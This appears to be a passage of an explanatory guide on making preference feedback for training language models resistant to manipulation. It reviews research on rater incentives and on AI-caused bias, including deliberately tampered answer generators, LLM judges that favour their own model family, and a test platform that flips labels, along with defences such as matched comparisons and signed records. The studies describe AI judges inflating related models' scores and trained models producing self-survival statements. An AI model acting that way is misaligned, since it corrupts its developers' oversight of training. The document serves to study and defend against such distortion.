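The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a payment rule from economics for people who openly have a stake in a decision. Suppose an electricity grid operator needs one of two households to turn off its heating, which would cost one household $3 and the other $5. If both report their costs truthfully, the operator chooses the $3 household and pays it $5, the cost the other household avoids. The chosen household would still receive $5 if it claimed its cost was $4, but if it claimed $6, it would not be chosen and would lose its $2 profit.

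People often can't put a price on turning off their heating, but they can say which of two arrangements they prefer. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate each person's costs from such comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, then calculate VCG payments from the estimates. They prove that the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons roughly halves that gain. They tested the method only in a numerical study of a local electricity market.

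The proof covers allocating resources, not training a language model, and it doesn't cover people who coordinate their lies. In the heating example, the second household could agree to claim a cost of $9 so that the first would receive $9 and share the extra money. To use VCG for recommendations, the shopping company would have to put a money value on what everyone affected would gain or lose, and X's seller would in effect be bidding for advertising.

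### Making raters earn their influence

A company that can't outbid the seller can still limit how much each rater affects the result. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method they introduced in 2007, called the influence limiter. It applies to a recommender that predicts whether a particular user will like an item:

1. When a rater submits a rating, the system records how much it changes the prediction.
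2. When the user later rates the same item, the system measures whether that change made the prediction more or less accurate.
3. The rater gains or loses credit accordingly.
4. The system limits the effect of his next rating so that the most harm it could do is no greater than his credit plus a small starting allowance.

Suppose the system measures accuracy by squared error and predicts a 50% chance that the user will like an item. If the user dislikes it, the squared error is 0.25. A newcomer with an allowance of 0.01 can raise that error to at most 0.26, so he can raise the prediction only to about 51%. If the user likes the item, the newcomer's rating reduces the error by about 0.01, which roughly doubles his allowance for the next item.

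To protect against n false accounts, the system sets each account's starting allowance at c/n, where c is the maximum acceptable total damage. An attacker with n accounts can then do at most c in net damage, whatever share of the raters is honest. Raters who want as much influence as possible also have a reason to be honest, because accurate ratings increase their influence.

This protection also makes the system ignore much of what honest newcomers contribute. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). If c is 1, preparing for 10,000 false accounts instead of 100 doubles that limit. They also prove that every method with this protection must lose information at about the same rate in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser. Therefore, no useful recommender can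 withstand an unlimited number of false accounts.

The guarantee covers only net damage, so a rater can gain influence through honest ratings and then use it to submit false ones. X's raters could gain influence on their other 190 comparisons and use it on the X pairs. The company could track influence for X separately, but then each rater would have only ten judgements in which to gain any. It would also need trusted judgements in place of the user's later rating. The method measures only the immediate effect of a rating, and Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker may be able to anticipate how a false rating will distort later predictions.

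### Weighting raters by verified accuracy

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, also base influence on past accuracy. In their setting, workers report how likely something is, such as congestion on a road, and the platform uses a weighted average of the reports to train a language model. Later it learns the truth, for example from sensors in the road, and updates each worker's weight:

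new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α controls how quickly errors reduce the weight. The form of the update affects whether workers gain by exaggerating. Suppose a platform gave full weight for an error of up to 0.2, half weight for an error of up to 0.5 and none beyond that. A worker who thought congestion was 60% likely would expect a weight of 0.3 if he said so, but 0.6 if he claimed 80%. With squared error, the same exaggeration raises his expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.28, so he earns more weight by reporting honestly.

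Hao and Duan show that workers can manipulate some common alternatives. Under expectation-maximisation, a worker can look reliable by siding with the majority. Taking the median avoids some incentives to lie, but it never gives the most accurate worker full influence.

They prove that, under their own rule, honesty maximises a worker's expected weight, and that over time the weighted average does nearly as well as the best single worker. After T updates with N workers, its total error exceeds the best worker's by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With 500 raters and monthly updates for a year, this limit is about 18, which is uninformative because the excess cannot be more than 12. Bringing the guaranteed average excess below 0.1 would take about 2,800 updates.

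In Hao and Duan's simulation with five workers, the most accurate worker held more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. They also trained GPT-2 to detect whether radio channels were in use, with five radio receivers acting as the workers, and their rule outperformed the alternatives. Neither experiment involved human workers who had to decide whether to lie.

The method depends on learning the truth afterwards, which Hao and Duan acknowledge is not possible for ordinary crowdsourced tasks. It also assumes that workers want weight for its own sake or for the pay that comes with it. X's raters would want weight to influence the results, and might report honestly only until they had enough.

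### Strategyproof RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes the opposite, that labelers care only about what the trained model does. Each of k labelers compares n pairs of answers. How much a labeler likes an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length or the brand it recommends, and the developer wants the model that satisfies labelers most on average. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a model he prefers by misreporting his preferences, whatever the others report.

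In the paper's example of severe damage from one labeler, the method estimates each person's preferences separately and then combines them. The labeler pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, such as exclamation marks. If answers with many exclamation marks happen to recommend the brand he likes, he can pull the model towards that brand by exaggerating his love of them, however many comparisons the others supply.

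With k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, which is 0.2% for 500 labelers. The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want what everyone else dislikes, and those two options may both be bad.

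As a compromise, the paper proposes the pessimistic median:

1. Estimate each labeler's preferences separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians the margins of error allow.

Taking the median of the scores, rather than the average, gives labelers little reason to exaggerate. In the earlier example, an evaluator who thought an answer deserved a 3 lowered its average from 5 to 4 by reporting a score below 3. If the median were 5, his honest 3 would already be below it, so reporting a lower score would not change it.

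The method avoids the worst-case result by assuming that the developer can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful if brand and product quality go together. Because it works with estimates, it is only approximately strategyproof. The amount a labeler could gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler, provided that those comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour. The upper bound on the loss of satisfaction includes a term that grows with k/√n, where k is the number of labelers. With 500 labelers and a single feature, and ignoring constants, reducing that term to 0.1 would take 25 million comparisons per labeler. The true requirement may be much lower, but the proof gives the shopping company no useful assurance with 200 comparisons per labeler.

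### One vote per question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, becomes strategyproof if labelers never make random errors and the training questions match those the model will face. Each labeler then has one vote on each question and cannot make it count for more by exaggerating. Real choices are noisy, so the result describes an ideal case.

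They also study a rule that picks a labeler at random for each question and follows that person's preference. It is strategyproof, but it can perform extremely badly when a few people care intensely about something that most people weakly oppose. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' calculations using real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible satisfaction. The calculations treated the recorded choices as honest, so they do not test whether the rule would discourage lying.

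The main difficulty for the shopping company is that these papers consider a labeler truthful if his choices reflect what he wants the model to do. Someone who wants the assistant to recommend X because the seller pays him is therefore truthful when he chooses X. If the company let a randomly chosen rater settle each close question, the assistant would recommend X 52.5% of the time, the same as X's win rate in the original data.

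## Feedback supplied by an AI system or its developer

When an AI system helps produce the feedback, the shopping company's data can favour X even if every rater is honest. The model in training usually writes the answers that people compare. Another model may judge those answers in place of people, and an outside service may store the labels and run the training. Whoever controls one of these steps can shift the result without bribing anyone.

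Such a shift does not show that anyone intended it. Researchers have deliberately built systems that distort feedback, and have measured biases in ordinary models without finding any sign of intent. This research found no case of a developer rigging its own training data, and did not show that a model distorts feedback to serve its own aims.

### Honest raters and lopsided answers

Suppose the company licenses the model that writes its answers, and the model's developer also sells advertising to X. In a new set of 1,000 X pairs (all these numbers are invented), the X answer is better written in 700 pairs, the rival's is better written in 100, and the two are equal in 200. Honest raters choose the better-written answer 80% of the time, whatever the brand, and split evenly when the writing is equal. X's win rate is then

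0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.68

This gives a reward gap of 0.75, more than seven times what 25 bribed raters achieved in the original example.

The tests on individual raters would not identify anyone responsible. Raters from the agency favour X no more than the others do, so the regression shows no effect. About 11 of the 500 raters choose X ten times out of ten, all honestly. Methods based on agreement would treat the consensus as a sign of reliability. Even a trusted set fails, because people with no stake would read the same answers and also choose X 68% of the time.

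Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested an extreme version of this problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts containing "can you" with a roughly equal mix of helpful answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI", a word that stood in for any bias, and poor answers that left it out. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%.

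When two answers differed in little besides the word "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself. The better writing also swayed human raters. Twenty online workers picked the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts, and "AI" appeared only in the best answer in 36% of cases and only in the worst in 1.3%.

Training amplified the bias, raising the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%, both with DPO and with RLHF using a separate reward model. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same selection method also amplified promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, as well as political propaganda and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

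These figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary company, because the poor answers were generated with instructions to give harmful advice without warnings, which almost any rater would reject. When the biased answers were only slightly better, selecting from 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%, and when quality was about equal, the share did not rise. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether a link between bias and quality arises in normal training. Such a link could have an innocent cause, for example if X publishes clearer product descriptions than its rivals and the model learned from them.

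### Why a fair reward model is not enough

The company might try scoring the rigged model's answers with a reward model from another source. Hahm and colleagues tested four, none of which favoured the word "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. All four still increased the bias when used to choose among the rigged model's answers, because they rewarded quality and the better answers were also the biased ones.

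A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of the assistant's answers are good and recommend X, and the other half are poor and recommend a rival. If a perfectly fair judge picks the best of four answers, X wins unless all four are poor:

1 − (1/2)⁴ = 94%

Three reward models designed to resist exploitation did not solve the problem either. With one, the share of biased answers still reached 100%. The other two limited it to 59% and 67%, but answer quality was lower. GPT-4.1 rated the resulting answers better than the starting model's 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the first.

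Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model did suppress the bias by the fifth round, though quality again improved more slowly. By then, both answers contained the word in almost two-thirds of the pairs, so those comparisons no longer rewarded it.

The team also built a detector that generates 512 answers to a prompt and checks whether they fall into two distinct groups with different rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the rigged model and two for an ordinary model. But its false positive rate in identifying the affected prompts was 56%, too high for practical use.

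### Comparing answers of equal quality

A matched comparison can separate a preference for the brand from a preference for the writing. The company takes 200 of the 1,000 pairs at random and hides the brand names. An editor with no connection to the model's developer then rewrites both answers to the same length, tone and level of detail, without changing the facts. The company restores the names and collects five judgements on each pair. It also scores the pairs with the reward model it trained on the original labels. The invented results might look like this:

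| Share choosing the X answer | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 68% | 50% |
| Reward model | 85% | 75% |

The raters' preference for X disappears once the writing is equal, so they were responding to the writing. The reward model still favours X, so it has learned to reward the brand. With 1,000 human judgements, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an 18-point drop is very unlikely to be chance, but this test could easily miss a two-point preference.

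If the raters had chosen X in 60% of the rewritten pairs, the writing could not explain all of their preference, and the company would return to the earlier tests.

Hahm and colleagues used a similar check on their reward model. In 1,000 pairs of answers with nearly the same content, it scored the answer containing "AI" higher 77% of the time, while the four outside models did so 13% to 30% of the time.

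The rewritten pairs can also replace the originals in training, but the company must make sure the assistant can write good answers that recommend other brands. Otherwise even a fair reward model will keep favouring answers that recommend X. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of reward models that favour flattering, wordy or vague answers, adds training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is marked as worse. This makes sense for padding, which rarely improves an answer. But marking every answer that recommends X as worse would create a bias against X, so the company would need well-written and badly written answers for both X and other brands.

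### Models that judge their relatives

Many developers now use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than hiring people. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. The contrast is oversimplified, since human raters can share biases too, but it explains why a judge's consistency is not evidence of fairness. A model can consistently add a little to the score of a certain kind of answer.

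If a developer sells the company both the judge and one of the models that write answers, the developer gains when the judge scores that model's answers too highly. Researchers have found this pattern in several models, but it is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them.

One solution is to use human scores as a measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people score each one. They then fitted, in simplified form,

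judge's score = leniency + b × human score + γ × own answer + λ × related answer + error

Here "own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "related answer" is 1 if another model from the same family did. The coefficients γ and λ play the same role as β in the earlier regression for labels. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra credit to their own answers and to those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Human scores are an imperfect control because, if the raters missed a real difference in quality that the judge detected, the difference would appear as favouritism in the regression.

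Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies mistook incompetence for favouritism towards a model's own answers. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and if it guesses, it chooses its own wrong answer half the time. They therefore compared how often a judge voted for its own wrong or inferior answer with how often it voted for another model's equally bad answer to the same question. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

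Some large models still had a substantial bias. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B supported its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers, although this result comes from only 58 questions. GPT-4 showed the opposite bias on one set of news summaries, supporting its own inferior summaries 23 points less than other models'.

A third approach compares how different judges score the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four model families to make 9,312 comparisons between answers from those families. No judge scored its own answers, but each scored answers from another model in its family. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%, a bias of 7.6 points. This bias doesn't show in the Yi judge's scores alone, because Yi's answers were weaker and the bias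 raised their support to about the level the judge gave other families' answers, which averaged 50.1%.

All four families showed this kind of bias, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. Accounting for human judgements of 248 of the comparisons did not reduce it. If a judge's bias turned an even contest into a 56.7% win rate, the reward gap would be 0.27, nearly three times the gap from the original 25 bribed raters. Awuni and colleagues studied evaluation and did not train a model on these judgements, so the 0.27 figure only indicates the possible scale.

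The bias may come from familiarity. Text from related models was more predictable to the judges, and accounting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. This is a reason not to attribute the scores to loyalty or self-interest, though it does not prove that predictability causes the bias.

Models can also be related through their training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. Their leakage score is the average percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the mean of two judges' win rates for that student. If a judge gives its student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the mean is 50% and the excess is 20% of that. Scores ranged from about zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to 27.9% for GPT-4o and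 Gemini. A company could miss this relationship because developers seldom disclose whose output they trained on.

### Checking an AI judge

The company can give the same pairs of answers to judges from unrelated developers and compare the results for each model that wrote answers. It should show every pair in both orders. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, reversing the order changed the winner 55% of the time. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict only half the time, so some judges were clearly choosing by position. Averaging the verdicts from the two orders cancels this effect, but turns contradictory verdicts into ties and can hide favouritism.

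Judges from different developers may still share a bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular model families. According to the paper, this probably affects any reward model trained on the open preference data that those families dominate. So the company also needs people with no stake in the result to judge a random sample of the pairs.

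Suppose the AI judge chooses X in 56% of all X pairs. On a random sample of 1,000 of those pairs, it again chooses X 56% of the time, while people choose X 50% of the time. The company can subtract the six-point difference from the judge's overall result. The typical error of the corrected figure is approximately

√((share of pairs on which they disagree − 0.06²) / 1,000)

If the judge and the people disagree on 10% of pairs, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, better than the 1.6 points from the 1,000 human labels alone. If they disagree on half, it is 2.2 points, so adding the AI labels makes the estimate worse. The AI labels stop helping once disagreement reaches about a quarter of the pairs. On close questions such as the original X pairs, where even honest people disagree half the time, the company should rely on the human labels alone.

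The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes research on combining plentiful AI labels with a small amount of good human data. This research proves that training can recover human preferences under certain conditions, but the method still needs human labels from people the company can trust.

### Altered labels on a training platform

Companies often train models with outside software or services, whose operators can access the labels after the raters have finished. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) built and tested their own training service that reverses preference labels on one chosen topic and otherwise trains the model as requested. They report no case of a real service doing this.

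In their experiment, a customer wanted a model to produce less hate speech, and about a quarter of the customer's 6,192 comparisons involved hate speech. When the service reversed all the hate speech comparisons, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% for one reward model and from 66.7% to 63.4% for another. When it reversed only a quarter of them, accuracy fell by two points for the first model and one point for the second, which a customer could mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. Language models trained with the altered rewards generally produced answers that a clean reward model scored lower. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the study used no human evaluation and tested no defences.

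If a platform reversed 125 of the choices against X, random back-checks would find few or none of the changes, as with the original bribed raters. Signed records are far more reliable. As soon as a rater submits a judgement, the company's own software adds a digital signature to the full record of it. The signature is a string of characters that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone edits the record. The company keeps the key and a copy of the signed records away from the platform. A computer can quickly compare all 100,000 labels with this copy, which would reveal all 125 changes and their common direction. The company should also sign the complete list of records so that it can detect any deletions or additions by the platform.

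Signatures don't help if the platform collects the judgements and alters them before anyone signs them. A dishonest platform could also leave the stored file untouched and train on an altered copy. To test for this, the company can train its own reward model from the signed records and compare it with the platform's on the rewritten X pairs. As before, it should train its own model more than once to allow for chance differences.
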